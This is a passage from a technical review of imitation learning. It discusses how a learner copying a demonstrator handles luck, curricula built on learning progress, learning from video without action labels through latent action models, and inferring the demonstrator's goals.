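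Their method, ESPER, replaces the outcome of each attempt with an average over similar attempts. It sorts attempts into clusters and adjusts the clusters until knowing an attempt's cluster no longer helps a second network predict random events in the environment, so the clusters don't depend on luck. The program then labels each attempt with its cluster's average reward and imitates the attempts with high labels. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised scores from −0.02 to 1.0 on the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048.

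The method in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* applies two losses to every trajectory. One trains the agent to imitate the trajectory's actions when pursuing the goals it reached. The other, a corrective loss, lowers the estimated chance that those actions reach the original goal if the trajectory ended far from it. The agent uses its own trajectories to learn which states are far apart, treating states a few steps apart as close. In a test with an obstacle, the agent got stuck with only the imitation loss, learned slowly with only the corrective loss, and did best with both.

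Another experiment shows how relabelling can entrench a bad habit. The experimenters first trained each policy to go right regardless of the goal. Policies then trained by ordinary cloning of relabelled trajectories never recovered, because relabelling counted each walk to the right as a success at reaching something on the right. An agent trained with the corrective loss performed almost as well as an unbiased one. So did an agent trained with contrastive learning, which uses states from other trajectories as negative examples and doesn't require failed attempts to be identified.

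### When the gambler is Bob

None of these experiments tested a correction on a demonstrator with hidden goals, so applying their results to Bob is an inference. The learner has no record of when Bob was trying to reach $g$, so it can't count his falls into the ditch as failed attempts. CLIC would store the falls only under whatever Bob changed, so every demonstration of $g$ would be a success. The last row of the table shows this case, in which the gamble seems certain to work. The corrective loss, USHER's policy goal and the final step of Eysenbach and colleagues' correction all require the missing information about when Bob was pursuing $g$.

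We can count how often each of Bob's actions led to $g$ without knowing his goals, but the count doesn't distinguish between failing to reach $g$ and not trying to. If he sets out on the safe route 100 times but turns off after one step on 90 of them because he is going somewhere else, the safe route's estimated success rate would be 0.1 × 0.81, or about 0.08, compared with 0.2 for the gamble. ESPER's averages could be wrong in the same way if its clusters mix trajectories with different purposes.

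Q-learning can avoid both errors if the learner labels Bob's transitions with goals chosen without looking at the outcome. It could use random goals, or every goal, as the all-goals network of Matthews and colleagues does. Bob's 80 falls into the ditch would then lower the gamble's estimated value for reaching $g$, whatever he wanted. Turning off the safe route would not lower that route's value, because Q-learning's update uses the value of the best next action. The learner would still need some examples of the route's later steps, from Bob or from its own practice. The margin loss would remain a problem because it trains the learner to imitate somebody's actions for $g$, so it would still raise the gamble's value in the 20 lucky cases.

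CLIC's results provide little evidence of how serious this is. Fournier and colleagues assume that Bob's only imperfection is his sticky actions, and nothing in the grid resembles a ditch. A repeated step delays him but doesn't stop him from finishing the job, so his successful trajectories include these slips.

The learner's failures in its own practice also count, because CLIC keeps them in the same replay buffer as Bob's copies. In the gambling example, the learner will often try an action it overestimates. If it starts with Bob's 20 lucky copies and then gambles ten times with two successes, the buffer holds 22 successes in 30 attempts. The estimate falls to 0.73, below the safe route's 0.81. This correction does almost no harm in simulation, but a physical robot would have gone into the ditch eight times.

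## Choosing which observed outcomes to practise

Practice can correct what the learner wrongly picks up from Bob, but practice time is limited. If CLIC's learner spread its practice and imitation evenly over everything Bob changed, it would keep rehearsing objects it had already mastered and trying to open a lock that only Bob has the key to. Fournier and colleagues therefore make it favour objects on which its success rate has recently changed.

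### Learning progress

For each object $i$, the learner tracks its competence $C_i$, the success rate over its last 100 attempts. Learning progress is the absolute difference between this figure and the same figure one window earlier:

$$LP_i = \bigl|\,C_i^{\text{now}} - C_i^{\text{before}}\,\bigr|$$

With $N$ objects, the probability of choosing object $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{LP_i}{\sum_j LP_j}$$

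CLIC sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the learner makes 20% of its choices uniformly at random and 80% in proportion to learning progress. It uses the same probabilities to decide what to practise and what to imitate.

Suppose there are three objects: a handle the learner has mastered, a lamp it is getting better at, and a lock it cannot open. The last column shows what would happen if the learner's competence on the handle dropped to 0.80.

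| Object | Competence before | Competence now | Learning progress | Probability | Probability if the handle drops to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| Lamp | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| Lock | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The absolute value matters because a network that trains mostly on the lamp may forget how to turn the handle. The drop in performance then counts as progress, so the learner goes back to practising the handle. Because some choices are uniform, the learner also tries the lock occasionally, in case it has become able to open it.

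Unlike a causal test of Bob's trajectories, competence can show whether the learner could repeat what Bob did, because it is based only on the learner's own attempts.

### When it helps to choose

Fournier and colleagues compared this learner with one that chose objects at random, in three versions of the grid with six separate objects. Bob operated all six objects in every version, but the learner could operate six, three or only one, depending on the version. Choosing by learning progress brought no benefit when the learner could operate all six. It led to faster learning than random choice when the learner could operate three, and the advantage was larger when it could operate only one.

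The formula suggests why. If the learner is improving equally on every object it can operate, it spends the following shares of its effort on those objects:

| Objects the learner can operate | Random choice | Choice by learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 50% | 90% |
| One | 17% | 83% |

In the version with only one object that the learner could operate, its progress on that object jumped at around 50,000 steps, so it practised and imitated that object more and imitated an object that only Bob could operate less. The random learner imitated both equally often. It gained little from having fewer objects to master, and its results varied more between runs because they depended on how early it discovered the object it could operate.

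In the nested world, the learner can operate every object, but it sees far more demonstrations of the easy ones because Bob has to operate them to reach the hard ones. At step 400,000 in one experiment, the random learner had not yet mastered object 3 and was still using imitation steps on objects 1 and 2, which it had already mastered. The learner guided by progress almost stopped imitating object 1 once its competence there reached 1, apart from the uniform choices, which still give each object about three of every 100 imitation steps. It also learned more objects, and learned them faster. This advantage was largest when Bob taught the objects in order, and was clear only early in training when he picked them at random.

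### Bob as a mentor

Teaching the objects in order requires a version of Bob who knows how well the learner is doing. In the world with six separate objects, this Bob demonstrated object 1 until the learner's competence on it passed 0.9, then moved on to object 2, and so on. If competence on an earlier object fell below 0.9, he went back to it.

The learner guided by progress followed Bob's order strictly and almost always learned one object at a time. Bob's demonstrations raised its competence on the current object, so it also chose to practise that object on its own until it stopped improving. The random learner began in Bob's order but then learned some later objects by itself before he had demonstrated them.

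Following Bob's order did not speed up learning overall. The six objects have nothing in common, so mastering one doesn't help with the next, and Fournier and colleagues report that the network overfits when it trains on a single object. They compare Bob to a caregiver who influences the order in which an infant discovers toys. Anyone who controls what such a learner sees can probably steer what it learns first without changing its reward or code.

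### Progress without a demonstrator

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) had already used the same formula for a simulated robot arm that learned alone. The arm could learn four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, lifting it to a target and stacking it on another cube. The experimenters added up to seven impossible kinds, all of which involved pushing cubes that moved at random beyond the arm's reach. With seven impossible kinds, an arm that chooses at random spends only 4 in 11 attempts on goals it can learn. The advantage of choosing by progress grew with the number of impossible kinds.

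In another test, the experimenters shifted the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. The arm regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes when it used progress to choose which outcomes to practise, compared with 78,000 when it chose at random.

CURIOUS also uses the probabilities to decide what to learn from old experience. If pushing has a probability of 0.6, 60% of each training batch comes from episodes in which the cube moved, whatever the arm's goal was at the time. The arm thus uses its own incidental outcomes much as CLIC's learner uses Bob's.

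### Progress that comes late, and progress that isn't there

The learner can measure its progress on a goal only after practising it. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate lags behind the arm's true progress, so the arm keeps practising goals it has mastered and is slow to start on goals that have just become learnable. They reserve 10% of episodes for self-tests without exploratory actions, which give a cleaner measure of competence but leave less time for practice.

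A learner can't measure its progress on an object before its first success. If each attempt to operate the object has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, there is about a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the object will look the same as an impossible one. In CLIC, 100 attempts take 20,000 steps. Bob's demonstrations can produce the first successes, but CLIC also uses learning progress to choose what to imitate. If the learner is improving on something else, the object gets little more than its uniform share of the imitation steps until those successes come.

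Noise can also look like progress. Suppose the learner wants a weathervane to point north, and the wind turns it north in half of all attempts whatever the learner does. The learner's success rates in two windows of 100 attempts will differ by about 0.06 on average by chance. If the weathervane replaced the handle in the three-object example, the learner would choose it about a quarter of the time. Objects that the learner always or never succeeds with don't have this problem, because their success rates are steady.

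Noise is a greater problem for programs that seek out whatever they predict badly, since random events never become predictable. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) let a program choose which of four groups of images to train on, with label noise ranging from 0% to 75% across the groups. When the program followed its prediction error, it concentrated on the noisiest group. Their alternative takes the change each example would make to the network and compares it with a running average of recent changes. Random labels push the network in inconsistent directions, which cancel out in the average. With this signal, the program divided its time almost evenly among the four groups. When the labels were learnable, it started with the groups on which it was improving fastest, but it learned no faster overall than when it chose at random.

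Blad and colleagues also point out that a network's error can stay flat for a long time and then fall suddenly. A measure based on recent change in error shows no progress during the flat stretch, even if the network is changing in ways that will soon lower the error.

### Thousands of goals

Tracking a separate success rate for each goal becomes impractical when there are many goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent built on a small language model in a text-based world with 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene with no water for the plants it depends on. Over 500,000 training episodes, each goal would get 20 attempts on average, a fifth of what CLIC needs to measure competence once.

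MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of the goal. It measures progress as the difference between the current prediction and that of an older version. Similar goals get similar predictions, so success at growing one plant also raises the estimates for other plants. The agent that used MAGELLAN was the only one to reach 90% success in every category of possible goals without expert help. An agent whose goals experts had sorted into groups, with all the impossible ones in a separate group, learned faster.

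### Progress on what?

Even a perfect measure of progress would not always identify the best goal to practise. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives three conditions under which it would: all goals matter equally, practising one does not affect performance on the others, and practising one does not change how much the learner can gain from later practice. CLIC's six separate objects nearly meet these conditions, but the nested world does not, because a learner that can operate object 1 can learn object 2 more easily.

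They tested the idea in the survival game Craftax with 256 goals. When all the goals mattered equally, choosing goals by learning progress beat choosing them uniformly. In tests where only one goal mattered, the standard method counted progress only on that goal, so it had no progress to measure until the first success. Their own method has a language model judge, before training, which goals are likely to help with which others, and then credits progress on the helpful ones. The table shows average success rates after about 1.5 billion steps.

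| Target | Progress on the target only | With credit for helpful goals |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

For wood, the agent with the added credit practised smaller amounts first and moved on to 64 as it became reliable at those. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at a similar level, but the new one reached it sooner. Each average covers only five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

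Learning progress also doesn't measure whether an outcome is desirable. If Bob knocks over a vase and the vase is on the learner's list of objects, the learner will probably improve quickly at knocking it over and practise until it has mastered this. It will then mostly stop practising but keep the ability. Pappalardo and colleagues' formula includes a weight for how much each goal matters, so a designer could set the vase's weight to zero. That would not reliably prevent practice, because their method is designed to practise zero-weight goals that help with others. The designer would also have to think of the vase in advance.

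### Choosing whom to ask, and when

Demonstrations can reduce the exploration a learner needs to find out where it can make progress. Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space*, note that a learner has to explore at random to map its progress, which is inefficient if it can reach only a small part of a large space of goals. They propose that a teacher show the learner some goals it can reach.

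Nguyen and Oudeyer (2014), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, developed this into a method for a simulated robot arm with a fishing rod. The arm learns to land the float at any chosen point on the water, and each cast depends on 25 numbers. After every 30 casts it receives a demonstration, which a human can record by moving a physical arm by hand. The learner tries small variations of that movement and adds where the float landed to its possible goals. It then goes back to choosing its own goals, mostly in regions of the water where its competence is changing fastest.

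Competence here depends on how close the float comes to the goal, so the learner can detect progress before it has reached any goal, whereas CLIC's learner relies on a success rate and has to succeed first.

In that experiment, demonstrations arrived on a fixed schedule. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013), in *Strategic Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling*, let the learner decide when to ask for one and whom to ask. A simulated arm had to learn both to throw a ball and to place it at different angles. It could practise alone or ask one of three teachers: an expert at throwing, an expert at placing, and a second expert at placing whose movements did not translate well to the arm. With each teacher, it could either mimic the movement or emulate the outcome, aiming for the same result with movements of its own. It chose among these seven options, and among goals, by measuring how much progress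 each brought.

The arm seldom mimicked the teacher whose movements did not translate to its own body, but it emulated both placing experts about equally often. It rarely asked the throwing expert about placing. Over time it relied more on its own practice and spent more of its effort on placing, the harder skill. It made smaller errors than arms that only explored alone, only mimicked or only emulated.

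CLIC's learner cannot choose how to use a demonstration. When it imitates Bob, it always trains on his actions as well as the outcome, even if it would do better to find its own way to reach that outcome. Nguyen and Oudeyer allow for demonstrated outcomes that are "intentional or unintentional", as CLIC does. However, their teachers answer requests with demonstrations from a prepared set that covers the reachable outcomes evenly, while Bob demonstrates only what he happens to do.

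### Learning from experts without a rule for it

All these learners have a built-in rule for using demonstrations. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an ordinary reinforcement learner would learn from experts simply by being near them. In their main test, several agents share a grid with three identical goal tiles, which each agent has to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. An agent earns 1 for the first tile it reaches and 1 for each correct tile after that, and it loses 1.5 for each wrong one. The novice sees an expert only when one is within its field of view, and it has no record of the expert's actions. Agents turn from red to blue as they collect rewards, which shows who is doing well.

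Ordinary novices learned nothing useful from the experts. In every run, they settled for reaching one tile and then stopping. Ndousse and colleagues trace this to the learning rule, which changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the novice's own discounted reward after step $t$. Suppose an expert unlocks a door, the novice sees it, and the novice earns nothing in that episode. Every term in the sum is then multiplied by zero, so the novice learns nothing from what it saw. Q-learning has a similar weakness, since without any reward all the Q-values sink towards zero. CLIC avoids this by calculating a reward for each change Bob makes.

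Ndousse and colleagues instead gave the novice a second task, predicting what it would see next. Its prediction is wrong whenever an expert acts unexpectedly, so the novice has to learn how experts behave even when it earns no reward. In most of the five runs, the novice ended up outperforming the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful novices waited while an expert found the order by trial and error and incurred the penalties, then followed that expert. Novices with the prediction task but no experts to watch did not solve the problem.

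The prediction task trains the novice to model everything the expert does, and the novice's own reward then determines what it copies. But the experts earned the same kind of reward as the novices, so the novices copied what the experts were trying to do. Ndousse and colleagues leave the study of experts with different goals to future work.

Some novices also became dependent on the experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one that could previously find the order by itself began to do worse when alone. When the researchers switched it to 75% solo and 25% shared episodes, it kept both abilities and did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

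## Learning when the demonstrator's actions cannot be seen

CLIC's record of a demonstration includes every action Bob takes, but a video would show only the states he passes through. In the row of cells where Bob turned a handle and opened a door, a video would show him in cell 0, then cell 1, then cell 2, and then the handle turned. The learner could still relabel these states, but it could not determine from them which of its own actions to use in cell 2, and it could not calculate either of CLIC's losses.

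Learning from a record of states or images without actions is called imitation from observation. It would give learners far more demonstrations, because videos of people using their hands are plentiful, while recording a robot's actions takes a robot and usually a skilled operator. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies data collection and use as one of the field's two main bottlenecks, along with generalisation.

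### Filling in the actions from the learner's own experience

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, have the learner work out the missing actions from what it knows about its own body. Before any demonstration, the learner acts at random and records the results. It uses this record to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the probability that action $a$ led from one state to the next:

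$$P(a \mid s, s')$$

The learner then uses the model to infer the most probable action between each pair of consecutive states in the demonstration, and trains a policy by behavioral cloning on the states and inferred actions.

In the row of cells, the learner would find through random practice that it gets from cell 0 to cell 1 only by going right, and that it stays in cell 2 only when it touches something. The learner would then correctly label Bob's six steps as right, right, touch, right, right, touch. CLIC could then relabel and train on the trajectory as usual.

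The inverse model takes as input only the part of the state that describes the agent, such as its position or joint angles. The same model can therefore be used for many tasks, and the learner needs no further practice before it imitates a new demonstration. However, the model can't distinguish actions that differ only in their effect on objects. If the agent could "push" and "pull" instead of "touch", both actions would leave it in the same cell, and the learner could not tell which one Bob had used.

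Random practice may also miss the situations that matter, since a robot that moves its arm at random will seldom turn a key. Torabi and colleagues therefore describe an optional second phase, in which the learner tries out its cloned policy, adds the results to its experience and retrains both the model and the policy. In their survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that the method needs a lot of exploration, which can be risky on a physical machine, and that errors compound as they do in ordinary cloning.

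### Matching changes of state

A learner can also imitate Bob without ever working out his actions. It trains a discriminator, the kind of network that Ding and colleagues used to tell an expert's transitions from the learner's, but shows it only pairs of consecutive states. In GAIfO, the best-known method of this kind, the network estimates the probability $c$ that a pair came from the demonstrator. Burnwal and colleagues give the resulting reward as

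$$r = \log c - \log(1-c)$$

A change of state that looks 80% likely to be Bob's doing gets a reward of about 1.4. The reward is 0 if the change is equally likely to be Bob's or the learner's, and about −1.4 if it looks only 20% likely to be Bob's. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to find actions of its own that earn this reward.

The discriminator needs pairs of consecutive states because single states may not distinguish the imitator from the expert. Burnwal and colleagues describe an expert who walks clockwise round a circle and an imitator who walks counterclockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so a discriminator that compares single states can't distinguish them, even though they always move in opposite directions.

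GAIfO can train only on fresh attempts by the current policy, so it can't reuse old experience as Q-learning does. Its discriminator can also be unstable. Like a policy cloned from Bob's behaviour, GAIfO reproduces his mix of activities and has no input for a goal. Ding and colleagues' method can also learn from states alone, but it avoids this problem by giving the discriminator a goal as well. Relabelling could supply that goal for Bob's trajectories.

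### Compressing the change between frames into a code

Inferring actions and matching states both require the learner to practise in Bob's world. A latent action model can do most of its learning from video alone. LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023, is the basis for many of these models. It trains two networks together on consecutive frames $o$ and $o'$:

$$z = \text{inverse}(o, o') \qquad \hat{o}' = \text{forward}(o, z)$$

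The inverse model turns the two frames into a short code $z$, called a latent action. The forward model predicts the next frame from the current frame and the code, and training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{o}'$ and $o'$. The forward model never receives the next frame, so its only information about what changed comes from the code. The code is too short to hold a whole frame, and if only Bob moves, the most compact way to encode the change is to encode what he did.

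On a video of Bob in the row of cells, the model might produce one code whenever he steps right and another whenever he touches something. The codes have no names at this point. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, describe the usual procedure in three stages:

1. Train the two models on all the video.
2. Use the inverse model to label every step with a code, and clone a policy that predicts the code from the current frame.
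3. Use a few trajectories with known actions to train a decoder from codes to actions.

The third stage needs few labels because the decoder only has to learn, for example, that the first code means "right".

There is good evidence that this helps real robots. In *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to predict latent actions before the usual training on robot demonstrations. Over four tasks with a physical arm, such as stacking and placing objects, this raised the number of successes from 259 to 317 in 400 trials. The arm succeeded 85% of the time after 10,000 steps of training on demonstrations, compared with 76% after 40,000 steps without latent actions. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes without any robot videos, using only unlabelled videos of people. It then keeps the inverse model fixed while a robot policy trains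 on demonstrations with actions.

### When something else moves

The trouble starts when the video contains changes that Bob's actions didn't cause. The simplest analysis treats a frame as a list of numbers and divides the change between frames into two parts:

$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the change due to the action and $\varepsilon$ is the exogenous change. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) proves that if both models are linear and neither kind of change is correlated with the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis of $q + \varepsilon$, which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. The code therefore describes the largest changes, whatever caused them.

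Suppose Bob's hand moves left or right in front of a curtain that blows about in the wind, and the code can hold only one number. On average, the hand contributes 1 to the squared change between frames and the curtain contributes 9. The forward model's error is therefore 9 if the code describes the hand, but only 1 if it describes the curtain. Training reduces this error, so the code will end up describing the curtain, and a decoder won't be able to recover Bob's actions from it.

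A longer code could also represent the hand, but it would still include the curtain, because the curtain's new position appears only in the next frame and the forward model can get that information only through the code. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove for the linear case that when exogenous change affects every part of the frame's description, any code that minimises the prediction error must include some of that change.

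They also demonstrated this leak in a large nonlinear model trained on robot videos, using pairs of videos with the same movement but a different robot drawn in. The inverse model received a current frame with robot A and a next frame with robot B, and the forward model then predicted the next frame from the current one. The prediction looked like robot B, whereas a code that described only the movement would have produced robot A in its new position. Compared with ordinary predictions, the match to the true frame of robot A was 7.3 decibels worse (about five times the squared error), while the match to the frame of robot B was only 1.9 decibels worse (about one and a half times the squared error).

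The size of the exogenous change is how often the surroundings change multiplied by how much each change alters the description of the frame. The curtain's 9 could come from moving in half of all steps and contributing 18 each time. An engineer can't change how often the curtain moves in an existing video, but can reduce the effect of each movement by replacing raw pixels with the output of a network that responds less to backgrounds. If this reduced the 18 to 1 and left the hand's contribution unchanged, the curtain would contribute 0.5 on average and the code would describe the hand. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, attended to the objects being handled, while one trained on pixels often attended to the background.

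Their analysis also explains why action labels help. The label "left" is the same whatever the curtain does, so training the code to predict the label makes the code depend less on the curtain. Another remedy uses two recordings of the same movement in different surroundings. The code from one recording has to predict the next frame of the other, so only changes that both recordings share help with the prediction.

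### A few labels, or an outline of the agent

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how much moving surroundings impair latent action learning. They recorded 5,000 trajectories for each of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing body colours. They scored each policy against one cloned from the full dataset with every action known.

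With these distractors, LAPO did worse than cloning the few trajectories that had action labels. Nikulin and colleagues then improved it by comparing frames up to ten steps apart, predicting a compressed description of the next frame instead of its pixels, and lengthening the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. The new codes were eight times better on a linear probe, which tests how well a simple formula can recover the true action from the code. But the resulting policies improved by a factor of two at most, and were only slightly better than cloning. The long code contained the action along with a lot about the background, and the policy had to learn to predict all of it.

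The largest gain came from using the action labels earlier. Nikulin and colleagues had labels for at most 128 trajectories per body, about 2.5% of the data, which they had reserved for the decoder. When they used the same labels to train the codes as well, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, to a score of 0.44. The standard practice of learning codes first and using labels only at the end therefore wastes much of the labels' value.

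Fechner and colleagues proposed a remedy, MaskLAM, that needs no action labels while the codes are being learned. It relies on the agent usually occupying a different part of the picture from the distractors. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, an existing image-segmentation model, outlines the agent in every frame. MaskLAM then counts prediction errors only inside the outline. In the curtain example, describing the hand reduces this error from 1 to 0, while describing the curtain doesn't reduce it.

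The table gives average scores with distractors, where 1 is the performance of the expert that produced the data. The control suite is an easier version of the one Nikulin and colleagues used, and Meta-World is a set of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. Every method also used labels to train its decoder.

| Method | Action labels used to learn the codes | Control suite | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
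| LAPO | none | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| LAPO with the scene divided into objects | none | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Nikulin and colleagues' method with labels | 128,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| MaskLAM with outlines from SAM 2.1 | none | 0.36 | 0.83 |

In the control suite, using the outline closed just over half the gap between LAPO and the method with labels. On the arm tasks it worked slightly better than using labels, but so did dividing the scene into objects. The outline doesn't have to be precise or complete. The probe's error hardly rose when Fechner and colleagues hid up to 75% of the agent, and it stayed lower than the other label-free methods' error when they shrank or expanded the outline by up to three pixels. But all these distractors were artificial, and a video of a crowded kitchen may be harder.

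MaskLAM keeps the whole input frame because an agent's movement can depend on things outside its outline, such as the cup a gripper is approaching. Blacking out everything outside the outline worked equally well in these tests, where the agents mostly moved under their own power. For a learner watching Bob, the code would describe what his body did, and the objects outside the outline would provide the outcomes for relabelling. The learner would still need a causal test to distinguish changes Bob caused, such as an opened drawer, from other changes, such as a curtain moved by the wind.

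These remedies may be unnecessary on more ordinary robot data. Bu and colleagues compared seven ways to learn codes on three simulated robot benchmarks, and plain LAPO had the highest average success rate. Adding a constraint based on optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel, made LAPO perform worse, although Lee and colleagues' theory predicts that optical flow should help in the same way as action labels. The best code length was 32 numbers, compared with Nikulin and colleagues' 8,192, probably because little except the robot moves in such recordings, so a short code has room for the action. Bu and colleagues also found that probes only roughly predict how well a robot will perform, which fits the gap between the eightfold and twofold improvements above.

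### When the bodies differ

Even a perfect record of Bob's actions may be useless to a learner with a different body. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a slow robot watching a fast one. If the fast robot covers a metre in one step and the slow one only half a metre, none of the slow robot's actions will reproduce the change. An inverse model trained on the slow robot's experience would still pick its most probable action, which would be wrong. A worn motor, a low battery or a slippery floor can cause the same problem between two robots of the same make.

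Some methods therefore train the inverse model to output "None" when the learner couldn't have made a change, and discard those demonstrations. Others let the learner skip the parts it can't follow. One policy picks a later state from the demonstration as a goal, and another chooses the actions to reach it. Burnwal and colleagues describe this as separating "where to reach" from "how to reach". The slow robot would cover the metre in two steps and then carry on.

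Latent actions don't remove the problem. Nikulin and colleagues trained codes on three of four simulated bodies, then used labelled data from the fourth to control it. Labels improved the codes here too, but the final policy was no better than one cloned from the labelled data alone. Their test was severe, with distractors and bodies as different as a cheetah and a humanoid.

*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation in the Era of Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that learn from videos taken with wearable cameras. One approach reconstructs the hand's movement in three dimensions and converts it into joint positions for the robot. The robot can stay within all its joint limits and still drop the object, because a video doesn't show how hard the person gripped or how slippery the surface was.

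Other methods in their survey copy the movement of the object instead. Robot See Robot Do reconstructs how the parts of an object moved in a single video, then plans how two robot arms can move them the same way. DexMachina trains robot hands to take an object through the demonstrated series of states, using any finger movements that work. X-Sim builds a simulation from the video, rewards the simulated robot for moving the object along the same path, and then transfers the policy to a physical robot. When only the object's movement is copied, a robot without fingers can use a suction cup to open a drawer that a person opened by hooking two fingers behind the handle.

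CLIC's learner does something similar when it practises a goal by itself, since its reward depends on the object's value and not on how the agent moved. Following the object's whole path also makes the reward less sparse, because a robot that opens the drawer a quarter of the way has already matched part of the video. But the robot has to find suitable movements by trial and error, and there will be some outcomes it cannot produce. Wang and colleagues also warn that an object can move as it did in the video while the task fails. For example, a robot might turn a childproof bottle cap through the right angle without pressing down, so the cap never comes off.

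So far, few methods handle all these differences together. Burnwal and colleagues list 29 algorithms for imitation from observation. They mark ten as able to learn from a different viewpoint and three as able to learn from a demonstrator with different dynamics, but none as able to do both. Robots that learn from human video usually also need some robot data with recorded actions. Wang and colleagues call for experiments that remove the human video from the training data, because otherwise it is hard to tell how much of a robot's skill came from watching people.

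## Copying outcomes or inferring what the demonstrator meant

CLIC's learner ignores what Bob wants and learns from everything he changes. The alternative is to infer what he was trying to do and learn only that. According to *What's Special about Human Imitation* (Subiaul, 2016), the psychological term "emulation" can mean copying either the end result of someone's actions or the intention behind them, without copying the means. The result and the intention differ whenever Bob changes something he had no interest in or fails to change something he cared about.

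### From behaviour back to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. The inverse problem has no unique answer. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because if every state earned the same reward, anything Bob did would be optimal. Several more sensible explanations can also fit the same behaviour. When Bob turns the handle and opens the door, he may want to leave, to let the cat in or to check the hinges.

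The learner can't identify Bob's goal by measuring what he spends the most time on. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) gives the example of a person who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding but doesn't enjoy flights twice as much as weddings.

A common remedy is to assume that the demonstrator favours behaviour with a high reward but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. Researchers call this the maximum entropy assumption. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal $g$ after the learner has watched a trajectory $\tau$:

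$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\,\frac{e^{R_g(\tau)}}{Z_g}$$

Here $p(g)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and $R_g(\tau)$ is the total reward the trajectory would earn if $g$ were the goal. $Z_g$ is the average of $e^{R_g}$ over all trajectories possible in the world, so it is large for goals that almost any behaviour would satisfy. If the candidate goal is "stay in the room", nearly everything Bob might do earns full reward, so his staying is weak evidence that he meant to.

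### When a detour counts as evidence

Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, use a version of this rule based on the cost $C$ of a path, such as its length. If Bob started at $s$ and has got as far as $q$, the likelihood of his path is

$$P(\text{path} \mid g) \propto \frac{e^{-C(\text{path from } s \text{ to } q)\, -\, C(\text{best path from } q \text{ to } g)}}{e^{-C(\text{best path from } s \text{ to } g)}}$$

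The likelihood is therefore $e^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of steps Bob would have wasted if $g$ had been his goal.

Suppose Bob crosses a room and opens a window, and a lamp comes on along the way. Either he wanted only the window open, or he wanted the lamp on as well. Before watching him, the learner gives the first goal a probability of 80% and the second 20%. The window is six steps away. In each row of the table, Bob takes the shortest route to the window that also switches on the lamp, so he wastes no steps if he wanted both.

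| What Bob does | Steps | Likelihood if he wanted only the window | Likelihood if he wanted both | Probability that he wanted both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushes the switch as he walks past | 6 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Stops on the direct route to press the switch | 7 | 0.37 | 1 | 40% |
| Goes out of his way to press the switch | 9 | 0.05 | 1 | 83% |

In the last row, prior times likelihood is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the first hypothesis and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the second, so the second has a posterior probability of 83%. CLIC would store "lamp on" in all three cases. The detour misled CLIC's learner in the row with the lamp and the radio, but it is useful here because it shows that the lamp mattered.

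The answer depends on how efficient the learner believes Bob to be. If it expects him to dawdle and counts each wasted step as only 0.3, the same detour raises the probability to 38%. The answer also depends on what else he could have done. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) points out that a detour is evidence of an intended subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been best. Suppose a sofa blocks the direct route, and the shortest open way to the window takes eight steps and leads past the lamp. Bob's nine steps then include only one wasted step, and with the original weight on wasted steps the probability drops to 40%.

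### On purpose or out of the way

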